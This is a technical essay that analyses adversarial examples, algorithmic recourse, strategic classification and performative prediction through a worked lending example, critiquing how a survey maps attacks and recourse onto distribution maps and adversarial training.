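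### The true label of a picture and of a person

Freiesleben, like Leemann and colleagues, treats the true label as a function of the input, so each input has at most one. This is nearly right for pictures, because people decide what a picture shows by looking at it, and they can do the same with an altered copy. Some handwritten digits could be either a 4 or a 9, but Freiesleben allows for this by saying that an input has no true label if even experts disagree about it.

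Unlike a picture of a panda, which shows what the correct label is, a loan application does not show whether the applicant will repay. Even the best rule for the lender with two features makes mistakes. An applicant who follows the straight-line advice reaches the input (−0.2, 0.2). Half of the people who had those figures all along would repay, and nothing in the figures distinguishes them from the other half. There is therefore no single answer to whether the model has misclassified this input.

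Leemann and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using the experts' decision in place of the true label. Their simulated committee always makes the same decision on the same file, but real experts might not. The researchers mention circumstances that only the experts can take into account. If those circumstances are missing from the file, two applicants with identical files can receive different decisions. The experts also see the model's score, f(x), so the researchers write the label as y(x) = g(x, f(x)), where g is the experts' judgement. A new model could therefore change the label of an unchanged file.

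Convincing the experts is also not the same as being able to repay. Under this definition, a forged payslip that deceived both the model and the experts would count as non-adversarial recourse.

Browne and Swift take the more radical view that when institutions use predictions to decide on loans, jobs or bail, "there is no independent ground truth outside the algorithmic decision". The decision does determine whether an applicant gets a loan, but whether she would repay it is a fact independent of that decision.

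Even the applicant with the invented pets does not quite fit the definition she is supposed to illustrate. She is deceiving the bank because nothing about her has changed, but Freiesleben's definition depends on the true label of the application. An honest applicant who owned those pets could have submitted an identical one.

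## Changing the data and changing the person behind it

A lender cannot tell from two identical applications which applicant will repay, but it might be able to if it knew how each applicant arrived at her figures. Research on recourse describes that history with structural causal models, which represent an action separately from the input it produces.

### Two routes to the same input

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term for everything else. The lender's equations, y = c + u and e = y + v, already have this form. Unlike equations in ordinary algebra, they have a direction, so raising repayment capacity y raises the credit indicator e, but raising e does not change y. Surplus income c is a cause variable, which means a feature that influences the true label, and the credit indicator is an effect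 variable, which means a feature that the true label influences.

An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. If the applicant changes her income, her capacity and her credit indicator change too. If she changes only her credit indicator, say by opening accounts she does not need, the equation e = y + v no longer applies to her and her capacity stays the same.

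Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use Judea Pearl's three-step method to predict what an intervention would do for a particular person. They infer the person's noise terms from her present features, make the change, and recompute the other variables with the same noise terms. The applicant has c = −1 and e = −0.6, so u and v add up to 0.4, but the lender cannot tell how much of that is u and how much is v. If she raises her income by 0.8, to −0.2, her capacity also rises by 0.8, whatever u is, and her credit indicator rises by 0.8, to 0.2. The best estimate of her capacity rises from −0.8 to 0, and her chance of repaying from 13% to 50%.

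She can also reach (−0.2, 0.2) with a forged payslip and a doctored credit file. Her real income and capacity then stay the same, and so does her 13% chance of repaying. The model receives the same input either way and makes the same prediction. Out of 100 applicants who start with her figures, about 13 would repay either way, 50 would default even with the higher income, and 37 would repay only if the rise in income were real. For those 37, the true label and the result of Freiesleben's test depend on whether the change was real or forged. A better measure of distance would not distinguish the attack from the improvement, because both start and end at the same points and differ only in the action that produced the input.

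### Three kinds of recourse

Karimi and colleagues use causal models to criticise turning counterfactual explanations directly into advice. In their example, a loan applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank, and the model approves people whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. A counterfactual explanation might be that he would be approved with a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But people in the example save 30% of their salary, so a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to his savings, and together these are enough for approval. Advice that ignores such effects can also fail. If a farming team moves its rice paddy uphill to improve the predicted yield, the colder air there may cancel the benefit.

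Their alternative, causal recourse, is the intervention that takes the least effort to reach a favourable prediction, taking into account its effects on other features. For 50 rejected people in the German Credit data, following advice based on counterfactual explanations took on average 39% more effort than causal recourse with a logistic regression, and 65% more with a decision tree. Karimi and colleagues assumed a causal graph and estimated its equations from the data, so the reliability of these figures depends on that graph.

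Causal recourse still aims to change the prediction. Applying it to the lender's applicant requires knowing only that her credit indicator equals her income plus 0.4, and the calculation doesn't use her repayment capacity. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, instead look for the action that takes the least effort and makes the true label favourable with a chosen probability.

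The three kinds of recourse can each give the applicant different advice. The table is for a case where raising her income by one unit takes her three times as much effort as directly raising the credit indicator by one unit, and where improvement-focused recourse aims for a 50% chance of repayment.

| Kind of recourse | What it searches for | Advice to the applicant | Her chance of repaying afterwards |
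|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | The closest input with a favourable prediction | Have an income and a credit indicator that are each 0.8 higher | Between 13% and 50%, depending on how she gets there |
| Causal recourse | The cheapest action that leads to a favourable prediction | Raise the credit indicator by 1.6 | 13% |
| Improvement-focused causal recourse | The cheapest action that makes the true label favourable with a chosen probability | Raise income by 0.8 | 50% |

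The advice from causal recourse depends on how much effort each change takes. Extra income raises the score both directly and through the credit indicator, so causal recourse would also recommend raising income if that took less than twice as much effort as raising the indicator. Improvement-focused recourse recommends raising income however much effort it takes, since nothing else the lender can see affects repayment. To reach an 80% chance, the applicant would need 1.4 more income instead of 0.8.

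König and colleagues tested the three kinds of recourse in four simulated settings. In three of them, the model relied partly on effect variables that people could easily change, and counterfactual explanations and causal recourse led to almost no improvement. One of these three settings simulated the hiring of programmers. Both methods recommended only that applicants polish their profiles on the code-publishing site GitHub, for example by saving changes more often. König and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that software can do this automatically. Improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a degree or gaining experience, which takes more effort. In the fourth setting, every feature was a cause, and causal recourse led to improvement about half the time, as expected from a method that aims just past a 50% threshold.

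These experiments gave the methods correct causal knowledge, which deployers rarely have. Improvement-focused recourse needs the full causal equations or at least the causal graph, and also the assumption that no hidden variable influences several of the others.

König and colleagues argue that a lender should care about the true label even if the applicant only wants the loan, because promising to honour advice that brings no improvement commits the lender to misclassification. If the applicant really improves and the model recognises it, the lender doesn't have to choose between making a bad loan and breaking its promise. Suppose a method produces improvement with probability γ, and the model accepts people whose predicted chance is above t. Under their assumptions, the model will then accept at least a share (γ − t)/(1 − t) of those who follow the advice. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, that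 is 90%. The guarantee relies on changes to causes preserving the relation between the features and the true label. The 50% chance that the lender's model assigns to (−0.2, 0.2) is correct for people who got there by earning more, but much too high for the forgers.

### People who change their features without advice

Applicants can change their features without a lender's advice. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which a Jury publishes a classifier and a Contestant then alters his features if acceptance is worth more to him than the change costs. Its example is the number of books in a family's home, which correlates strongly with success at school. If schools used this number for admissions, parents could fill an attic with unread books.

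Strategic classification, the study of such games, lies between adversarial attacks and recourse. The Contestant exploits the model, as an attacker does, and the Jury wants to limit the damage. But he spends his own effort or money to change his own features, and his goal is to get into the school rather than to make the model err, so a good student and a good school can both get what they want. Perdomo and colleagues count strategic classification as a special case of performative prediction.

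Vorobeychik doubts that the difference in aims matters mathematically. He argues that maximising error only approximates what real attackers want, and that the usual way of training models against attacks works with any assumption about how people change their inputs. He does see new questions in strategic classification, such as what happens when places are scarce and each applicant's best move depends on what the others do, or when a deployer can check some of what people report. Such a check might catch the forged payslip, but it would not catch the unread books, because the parents really own them.

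Recourse can come even closer to strategic behaviour. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) recommend the action that maximises the predicted score minus the cost of acting, which is also what a self-interested applicant would choose. A lender whose advice ignores the true label may therefore be telling people how to game its model, for instance by opening dummy credit card accounts. In their experiments on semi-synthetic and real credit data, models trained with causal effects in mind gave people less reason to alter features that do not affect the true label.

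Hardt and colleagues judge the Jury's accuracy by the Contestant's original features, which amounts to assuming that no alteration changes the true label. The deployer's natural defence is then to raise its threshold. If every applicant can add up to 0.5 to her score through cosmetic changes, and does so whenever it gets her the loan, a lender with a threshold of 0 accepts everyone who started at −0.5 or above, and its accuracy falls from 83% to 79%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 returns accuracy to 83%, because the people who reach it are exactly those who started at 0 or above.

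### Gaming and improvement

Some of the things people do to win a favourable prediction also improve the true label, though buying books does not make a child a better student. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) argues that a deployer should encourage the actions that improve the label. This is difficult because the deployer sees only features, not the effort behind them.

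Kleinberg and Raghavan illustrate this with a teacher who grades a test and homework. Students can study, which helps with both, or they can cheat on the test and copy the homework. An hour of cheating adds 1 point to the test, an hour of copying adds 1 point to the homework, and an hour of study adds 0.6 to each. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying. If the two count equally, an hour of study adds 0.6 to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 0.5, so students study. But if study added only 0.4 to each score, students could match an hour of study with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, and no grading scheme that rewards higher scores would make them study. They proved that, in their model, this kind of substitution is the only obstacle to encouraging the desired effort. Where it is impossible, a weighted sum of the features is enough.

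Their students know the grading scheme and always try to raise their grade. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead considers people who only want to be reasonably sure of passing, and who may not fully understand the classifier or what causes what.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines the distinction between gaming and improvement causally. Gaming changes the prediction but not the true label, while improvement changes both. Which one an action is depends on the direction of causation. An employer who rewards open-source contributions encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but encourages gaming if better programmers merely contribute more.

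Miller and colleagues show that a model that scores people only on the effect variable can still encourage improvement, so avoiding effect variables is too simple a rule for deployers. In their example, which has the same three equations as the lender's, this happens if changing the cause and the effect together is easier than changing the effect alone. A lender that looked only at credit files would encourage people to earn more if that were the easiest way to get a better file.

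They also proved that designing a model to encourage improvement is at least as hard as finding out what causes what. Suppose someone had a procedure that produced such a model whenever one existed. If she knew that either A causes B or B causes A, she could find out which by asking for a model that encourages people to improve B when A is all they can change directly. The procedure would produce a model if A causes B, and report that none exists if B causes A. Past data alone usually cannot show which causes which, although experiments can.

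People's reactions to a model can serve as such experiments. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) describes a deployer that learns which features affect the true label by watching what happens when people change them. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes that several methods of this kind work only for regression, where the model predicts a number, and not for classification.

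### The cost of guarding against gaming

When the lender raises its threshold to 0.5, it accepts the same people as it did before anyone gamed, but nearly a third of them now have to inflate their scores to get in. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the average cost that people with a favourable true label must incur to be accepted. If cost is proportional to the required rise in score, the lender's new threshold triples this burden. They proved for a broad class of costs that the social burden rises whenever a deployer gains accuracy by guarding against gaming. The burden can also fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and the gap grows as accuracy improves. Milli and colleagues recommend weighing accuracy against social burden and often choosing a threshold between the naive one and the most accurate one.

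The most accurate threshold may itself be too strict, because it is calculated as if everyone knows the rule and responds perfectly. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) point out that people would then bunch exactly at the threshold and leave a gap just below it. American credit scores from 2003 show no such pattern, although lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620. If people respond imperfectly, the best threshold is lower, which reduces the burden.

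Milli and colleagues also measure accuracy against a true label that people's changes do not affect. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, drop this assumption and get a more favourable result. Suppose u, the hidden part of repayment capacity, always lay between −1 and 1. A lender could then ignore the credit file and require an income of at least 1, and everyone who met the requirement would repay. If every applicant would raise her income by up to 2 to get a loan, only people with no chance of repaying at their present income would be rejected. The lender would make no errors, because applicants who might not have repaid would raise their incomes enough to do so. In the lender's actual model u has no limits, so the guarantee does not apply. Ignoring the credit file also lowers accuracy when nobody changes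 anything, since a model that uses only income is right about 75% of applicants instead of 83%.

Applicants can also gain from such strictness. Góis and colleagues count the later harm of an undeserved approval, such as losing a home after defaulting on the loan. If this harm is large enough, people are better off on average with a deployer that anticipates their behaviour, because some improve instead of gaming and others avoid a loan they could not repay. In one example this holds even though the harm is smaller than the immediate benefit of getting the loan. Applicants who care only about approval are still worse off with such a deployer.

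### Whether gaming is always wrong

Hardt and colleagues describe gaming as using methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" to gain an unintended advantage. This description covers the unread books but not the forged payslip. The causal definition covers both, so it does not by itself establish that gaming is wrong. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the word "gaming" often carries a moral judgement, usually made from the deployer's point of view. They cite Burrell and colleagues' argument that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to gain some control over a decision rule. König and colleagues also allow that gaming may be justified when a model serves a morally questionable purpose.

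Gaming can also correct a model's mistakes. Milli and colleagues note that even creditworthy Americans open credit lines just to raise their scores. Of every 100 people with the rejected applicant's figures, 13 would repay. If one of them opens a few accounts to raise her credit indicator, she is gaming, because her ability to repay has not changed, but the model now correctly predicts that she will repay. The other 87 can open the same accounts, and the lender cannot tell the two groups apart.

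## Attacks and recourse written as performative prediction

Performative prediction represents everything people do in response to a model, whether they earn more, open accounts or forge payslips, with one function, the distribution map D. If the lender uses a model with parameters θ, such as weights and a threshold, D(θ) is the distribution of features and true labels that the lender then faces.

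### Stable models and optimal models

The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is one person's features and true label, and the loss ℓ grows as the prediction gets worse. The model θ appears twice because it makes the predictions and also shapes the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that a deployer can lower its performative risk by learning, which means fitting the present data better, or by steering, which means pushing the population towards data that are easier to predict.

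A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss on D(θ), the distribution it induces, when that distribution is held fixed. Retraining on data from D(θ) then returns the same model. Neither property implies the other.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with biased coins, and their example can be restated with loans. Suppose a lender serves two equally large groups, and 70% of the first and 30% of the second would repay if predictions had no influence. A model with parameter θ predicts a repayment chance of 0.5 + θ for the first group and 0.5 − θ for the second. The lender offers cheaper loans to people with higher predicted chances, which makes them more likely to repay, so the actual chances are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction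 and the true label, which is 1 for repayment and 0 for default.

If the lender starts with θ = 0, it observes repayment rates of 70% and 30% and retrains to θ = 0.2. The rates then move to 74% and 26%, the next model has θ = 0.24, and the one after that has θ = 0.248. The sequence approaches 0.25, where the model predicts repayment rates of 75% and 25% and those shares repay. This model is stable and has a performative risk of 0.1875.

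The optimal model has θ = 1/3 and a slightly lower risk of about 0.1833. It predicts an 83% repayment rate for the first group, where 77% repay, and 17% for the second, where 23% repay. The lender accepts some forecast error because more extreme predictions move the groups' repayment rates further apart, which makes each group easier to predict. This steering lowers the lender's risk partly by causing more defaults in the second group.

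### When retraining settles down

The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which retraining converges as it does in this example. It uses three constants:

- ε, the sensitivity of the distribution map. If two models differ by a distance d in their parameters, the distributions they induce differ by at most εd. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
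- β, the smoothness of the loss. The gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss responds to small changes in the parameters, changes by at most β times any change in the parameters or in the data point.
- γ, the strong convexity of the loss. As a function of the parameters, the loss curves upwards by at least γ in every direction, so it has a single well-defined minimum.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, θ_PS, and retraining converges to it from any starting point θ₀. After t rounds of retraining,

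‖θₜ − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ · ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖

The proof bounds how much a change in the model can grow or shrink in one round. The change shifts the data by at most ε times its size, the shifted data change the gradient by at most β times that shift, and strong convexity ensures that the minimum moves by at most 1/γ times the change in the gradient. The next change in the model is therefore at most εβ/γ times as large as the last, and if this factor is below 1, the changes shrink toward zero. In the loan example, ε is 0.2 and both β and γ are 2, so the factor is 0.2 and each round closes four fifths of the remaining gap.

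A second theorem concerns the distance between a stable model and an optimal one, θ_PO:

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data point. This theorem needs strong convexity and a finite sensitivity but not the condition ε < γ/β. For the loans, with θ restricted to between 0 and 1, L is 2 and the bound is 0.4, while the actual distance is 0.083. When the bound is small, a deployer that keeps retraining ends up near the best model it could have chosen, even if it doesn't know how people respond. Searching for the optimal model directly is harder, because the performative risk can curve downwards even when the loss satisfies every condition.

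Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions for convergence is missing, and that without some limit on the map, a stable model may not exist. In their simplest example, the model is a single number between 0 and 1 that serves as the prediction for everyone. Everyone's true label is 1 if the number is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Retraining sets the number to match the labels, which then flip, so the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

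### How strategic classification became the standard case

The theorems don't specify why the data change. To run an experiment, a researcher needs a rule that produces a data set for every possible model, but real deployments yield only one data set per model, often after years. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of nobody who has recorded a distribution map from real deployments. Most researchers instead take a real data set and add an assumed response to the model, most commonly strategic classification.

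Perdomo and colleagues set this pattern with a procedure that draws a person's features x and true label y from the original data, replaces x with the features that maximise the person's benefit minus the cost of changing, and leaves y unchanged. The performatively optimal model is then the solution to the Jury's game in strategic classification, where the deployer moves first and anticipates the response. Their paper, which introduced performative prediction, could therefore give the first conditions under which retraining alone is enough to handle strategic applicants.

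In their simulation with credit data, the model predicts default, so applicants want a lower score. The benefit is linear in the score, and the cost grows with the square of the change. Every applicant therefore makes the same adjustment, x′ = x − εθ, to the features she can change, such as her number of open credit lines. This adjustment varies smoothly with θ, which suits the theorem, but it does so because the simulation assumes that applicants value every equal reduction in score equally. An applicant far from the decision boundary changes her features exactly as much as one just short of it, although the change gains her nothing if the lender only accepts or rejects.

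Kehrenberg and colleagues present attacks and recourse as "drop-in replacements" for strategic classification in this role. On this reading, their proposal is mainly practical, because methods for generating adversarial examples or recourse could supply more varied rules for how data respond to a model. Whether they can depends on the exact content of the rules.

### Changed inputs, changed predictions and changed labels

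A deployed model can influence which inputs it receives, and a change to an input can alter the model's prediction. These are separate causal links, and either can occur without the other. Both occur when a rejected loan applicant reads the advice she was given, raises her income and gets the loan.

Performative prediction concerns how a model influences the data. The survey describes attacks and recourse as small changes that achieve a different outcome, which concerns how an input affects the prediction. If a researcher computes an adversarial example for a photograph but never submits it to a deployed system, the small change alters a prediction but leaves the system's data the same. The same is true of a counterfactual explanation that its recipient never acts on. A model can also change the data without changing any individual's features, by driving away one group of users and attracting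 another. Kehrenberg and colleagues list a distribution map of this kind, in which only the proportions of two groups change.

An attack or a piece of advice becomes performative when someone acts on it and the deployer receives the resulting data. A person would act because the change required is small. The distribution map describes the data that arrive after people act, and it would have the same form if their changes were large or random.

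A prediction can also alter the true label directly, as when a bank's high interest rate makes default more likely. Kim and Perdomo (2022) isolate this effect in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*. In their model, the features x come from a fixed distribution, the deployer chooses a prediction ŷ, and the true label, which they call the outcome, is then 1 with probability p*(x, ŷ). They state that this model does not cover strategic classification, where the features change instead.

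The special case is simpler to optimise because the deployer can consider each person separately, but accuracy can conflict with other goals. Suppose a lender charges a low rate when it predicts repayment and a high rate when it predicts default. Among applicants with the same figures, 55% would repay at the low rate and 20% at the high rate. Predicting default would be right for 80% of them, and predicting repayment for 55%. A lender that wants accurate forecasts will therefore charge these people the high rate, while one that wants its loans repaid will charge the low rate. Kim and Perdomo proved that a single learned function can yield a near-optimal decision rule for each of many such goals, and that a deployer can learn this function from data collected while assigning predictions at random.

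Ordinary records may not be enough to learn how predictions affect people. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, point out that a deterministic model gives everyone with the same features the same prediction, so its records do not show how a different prediction would have affected them. They found exceptions, including predictions with some randomness and predictions that take only a few values, but in every case the deployer must have stored the predictions along with the features and labels. They also distinguish their work on the effects of predictions from research on recourse and counterfactual explanations, which studies how features affect predictions.

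An adversarial example is close to the reverse of outcome performativity, in which the prediction changes the label while the features stay fixed. The attacker changes the features and leaves the true label alone. In lending, however, an adversarial example can lead to outcome performativity. Suppose an applicant with a 20% chance of repaying at the high rate gets the low rate by forging her application. Her chance of repaying rises to 55%, assuming that the rate affects her as it does the people above. The lender's prediction, initially mistaken, is then more likely to be right than wrong. In image classification, the prediction doesn't affect the true label, so a picture of a panda still shows a panda after a network classifies it as a gibbon.

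### The attack formula taken literally

Kehrenberg and colleagues turn attacks into a distribution map by drawing a person or image from the original data and replacing the features x with

x′ = x + δ, where δ is the smallest change for which h_θ(x + δ) ≠ h_θ(x)

Here h_θ(x) is the class that model θ predicts. Since δ depends on θ, the altered data do too, and the formula does define a map of the required kind for models that use both classes. (If a model accepts everyone, no change alters its prediction and δ does not exist.)

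The formula applies to every input, whether the original prediction was right or wrong, and sets no limit on the size of δ. Every input therefore crosses the decision boundary. With two classes and fixed true labels, every correct prediction becomes wrong and every wrong one becomes right. A classifier with 95% accuracy falls to 5%, and one with 5% accuracy rises to 95%. In general,

error rate after the attack = 1 − error rate on the original data

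If the loss counts errors, the performatively optimal model is thus whichever non-constant model made the most errors on the original data. The lender should accept the applicants below its line and reject those above it, because the attack would then swap the two groups. No attacker would make that attack, since it would correct the lender's mistakes.

The formula needs a budget, which limits the size of the change, and an attacker who tries to cause errors. The budget also justifies assuming that labels stay fixed. Without it, even the smallest change that gets a 3 classified as a 9 may be large enough to produce a real 9, as Freiesleben's argument about the perfect classifier showed.

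Both conditions appear in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025). The paper calls adversarial examples a "specific type of performative shift" in which someone changes every test input, within an allowed set, to reduce accuracy as much as possible. It treats both adversarial examples and strategic classification as performative shifts in the inputs, and contrasts them with shifts in the labels, as when a discouraging prognosis makes a patient's illness worse.

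The table uses the lender's model from the earlier sections to show how much these details matter. The true labels are fixed, and an applicant is within reach if moving a straight-line distance of at most 0.5 in the two features takes them across the decision boundary.

| Who crosses the decision boundary | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 83% |
| Rejected applicants within reach | 81% |
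| All applicants within reach | 79% |
| Correctly classified applicants within reach | 70% |
| All applicants, however far away (the survey's formula) | 17% |

The 81% figure is for applicants who want loans, and the 70% figure is for a saboteur who wants the lender to be wrong. The saboteur would need to know which applicants will repay. Someone attacking an image classifier can see what each picture shows, but nobody knows in advance who will repay a loan, so the most damaging attack on a lender is more a worst case than a forecast.

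Kehrenberg and colleagues also quote a gradient-based map that Dong and colleagues used in experiments:

x′ = x − ε∇ₓRisk(x; θ)

Here ε is the step size, not the sensitivity. It limits how far the input moves, and the map does not require the prediction to change. The minus sign is a problem if Risk means the model's loss, as it does elsewhere in the survey. The gradient ∇ₓRisk points in the direction of fastest increase in risk, so subtracting it improves the model's predictions. An attack that aims to cause errors has to add the gradient, as the method of Goodfellow and colleagues does. The minus sign would be right if Risk were something people want to reduce for themselves, such as their predicted chance of default.

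Kirev and colleagues' description shows that these faults can be repaired. After the repair, however, attacks and recourse no longer share the aim of changing the input as little as possible. The attacker maximises the model's loss within a budget, while the applicant still looks for the easiest way to a favourable prediction.

### The recourse formula and the missing adviser

For recourse, the survey replaces the features with

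x′ = a(x), where a is the cheapest action for which h_θ(a(x)) ≠ h_θ(x)

The set of available actions can exclude impossible ones, such as growing younger. But the condition again requires only a different prediction, so a rejected applicant would move to acceptance, while an accepted applicant would take the easiest route to rejection, perhaps by closing a savings account. The formula should apply only to rejected people and require a favourable prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe another map, by Mofakhami and colleagues, in which only rejected applicants respond, by replacing some of their features with those of randomly chosen other people.

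The formula also omits the true label. Treating the label as fixed is reasonable for an attack, but recourse may change it. The survey notes that someone who finds a better-paid job on a lender's advice may actually become more likely to repay. To produce the new label, the map needs a causal model of what each action does, as well as a rule for the features.

Even with both repairs, the model alone does not determine the data, because the same θ can lead to different distributions depending on the advice that rejected applicants receive. Suppose every rejected applicant follows the advice and reaches the decision boundary, where the lender's model accepts her. If the advice is to raise the credit indicator directly, nobody's ability to repay changes. The lender then accepts the whole population, of whom half repay, and its accuracy drops from 83% to 50%. If the advice is to raise income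 instead, half of the people who follow it repay, up from a sixth, and accuracy is 67%.

A distribution map for recourse therefore needs a second argument, D(θ, π), where π is the deployer's advice policy: which method it uses, whom it advises, and which actions it recommends. The extra argument in Kirev and colleagues' map represents the original population, not the advice policy. The lender chooses π just as it chooses its model. Building a fixed π into D would keep the standard notation but hide this choice, because the standard theory treats D as a fact about the world that the deployer can only discover. Ordinary retraining would not help the lender choose π either, since each round looks for the best model on the current data and takes the advice that produced the data as given.

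In an attack, the deployer has no such policy. Attackers find their own changes, and the deployer influences those changes only through the model and its defences. People in strategic classification also work out their own best response. A lender that offers recourse works out the change for the applicant, so it bears some responsibility for the data it later receives.

### Whether the theorems apply

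Once an attack or a piece of advice is written as a distribution map, the map's sensitivity can help determine whether retraining will settle down. For the survey's attack formula, the sensitivity is surprisingly low in the simplest case, where a model accepts everyone whose single feature reaches a threshold θ. Under the formula, the entire population moves to θ (or just below it), so raising the threshold by 0.1 moves everyone by 0.1, and the sensitivity is 1. It can be much higher if the model also has a trainable weight. A model that accepts people when wx + b ≥ 0 has its boundary at x = −b/w, so when w is 0.01, changing b by 0.01 moves the boundary, and everyone on it, by a full unit. The sensitivity is then at least 100, and it grows without limit as w approaches zero.

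The loss is a harder obstacle to overcome. A deployer usually cares about accuracy, but a loss that counts errors jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so it is neither smooth nor strongly convex. A lender can train with a smoother substitute, as Perdomo and colleagues did with logistic regression, but any guarantee then applies to the substitute and not to the number of wrong decisions.

Jagadeesan and colleagues showed that this matters when people respond to a yes-or-no decision. Suppose again that each loan applicant can add up to 0.5 to her score by cosmetic means. If all of them do so whenever it gets them a loan, a threshold of 0.5 is stable, because nobody scores between 0 and 0.5 and lowering the threshold into that gap gains nothing. But if even 1% never respond, the gap contains a few honest applicants who are more likely than not to repay. Retraining lowers the threshold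 to admit them, the others respond to the lower threshold, and later retraining raises it again. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that, for classifiers that apply a threshold to one feature, no stable model exists when some randomly chosen people respond perfectly and the rest not at all. Retraining alternates between the original threshold and a higher one.

This can happen even when the distribution map has a finite sensitivity, as in their example with evenly spread features and a cost proportional to distance. In other cases, the map has no finite sensitivity. Let features be spread evenly between 0 and 1, let approval be worth 1, and let a move from x to x′ cost the difference between their squares. At a threshold of 1, everyone can move without a net loss. At 1.01, moving would cost the 14% of people with the lowest features more than approval is worth, so they stay near zero. For small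 increases in the threshold, this share shrinks only with the square root of the increase, so no finite ε bounds the map's sensitivity.

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a remedy that suits ordinary gaming. If each person responds to a slightly wrong idea of the threshold, people no longer bunch exactly at the true one. The distribution then changes smoothly, and there are at least locally stable models, which small adjustments would not improve. A field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren and colleagues provides evidence that people do respond imperfectly. An app rewarded participants if it guessed that they had a high income. Even participants who saw the exact rule varied widely in their responses, although they tended to change their features in the right direction.

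This remedy suits attacks and recourse less well, because in both a computer can calculate the change exactly. Precise control can leave visible jumps in a distribution, as it did in the scores of New York's high-school exit exams. Teachers who graded the exams knew the pass marks and lifted some students just over them. The jumps disappeared after reforms in 2012 largely ended the practice. A lender gives a rejected applicant a similarly exact target when it tells her the smallest change that would get her approved. Applicants may still miss the target because incomes fluctuate, but the more faithfully they follow the advice, the closer the data come to the case in which stability breaks down.

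Adversarial attacks usually target neural networks, whose loss is generally not convex in the parameters. Mofakhami and colleagues proved a version of the convergence theorem that requires convexity only in the model's outputs, which is much easier to satisfy. But as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, this version assumes that two models with similar outputs on the original data induce similar distributions. An attack can violate this assumption because it searches for inputs that the original data do not contain. Two networks may agree on almost every ordinary photograph but misclassify different slightly altered versions of those photographs, so the same attacker would send them quite different images.

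## Retraining a model against attacks

The usual defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs instead of the originals. Kehrenberg and colleagues write that, in terms of performative prediction, this defence "is equivalent to Repeated Gradient Descent", a method that takes one small training step on the data the current model induces, deploys the result, and repeats. They also write that robustness, the ability to stay accurate under attack, "parallels performative stability". The equivalence holds for a particular kind of attacker. The parallel with stability is weaker, because robustness is closer to performative optimality.

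### Training on the worst nearby input

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the goal of adversarial training as

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

S is the set of changes an attacker may make, such as all changes of at most ε to each pixel. The inner maximum is over changes δ in S, and gives the highest loss an attacker can cause for model θ on input x, whose true label is y. The outer minimum is over models, and gives the one with the lowest loss under such attacks. In practice, training alternates between attacking a batch of images with projected gradient descent and taking one training step on the altered images with their original labels. The attack on the next batch uses the updated network.

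The team tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An ordinary network correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered test images but 3.5% of attacked ones. After adversarial training, the same type of network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of attacked ones. The defence worked better on handwritten digits, where accuracy was 98.8% without an attack and 89.3% under the strongest attack.

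### The response term

Dong, Zhang and Ratliff (2021), in *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, separate the two roles of the model by writing R(θ₁, θ₂) for the expected loss of model θ₁ on the data that model θ₂ induces. The performative risk is then PR(θ) = R(θ, θ), and its gradient has two parts:

∇PR(θ) = ∇₁R(θ, θ) + ∇₂R(θ, θ)

The loss term, ∇₁R, measures how the loss changes when the model changes and the data stay fixed. The response term, ∇₂R, measures how the loss changes because people or attackers react to the new model. Repeated gradient descent follows only the loss term, so it can converge to a stable model that is not optimal.

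Adversarial training performs the same computation. It generates attacked data for the current model, treats the data as fixed, and takes a gradient step. The survey's claim therefore describes the algorithm correctly for any attack recalculated after each step. But Mądry and colleagues want the model with the lowest loss under attack, which is the performatively optimal model. Their method optimizes for that model only if the response term is zero.

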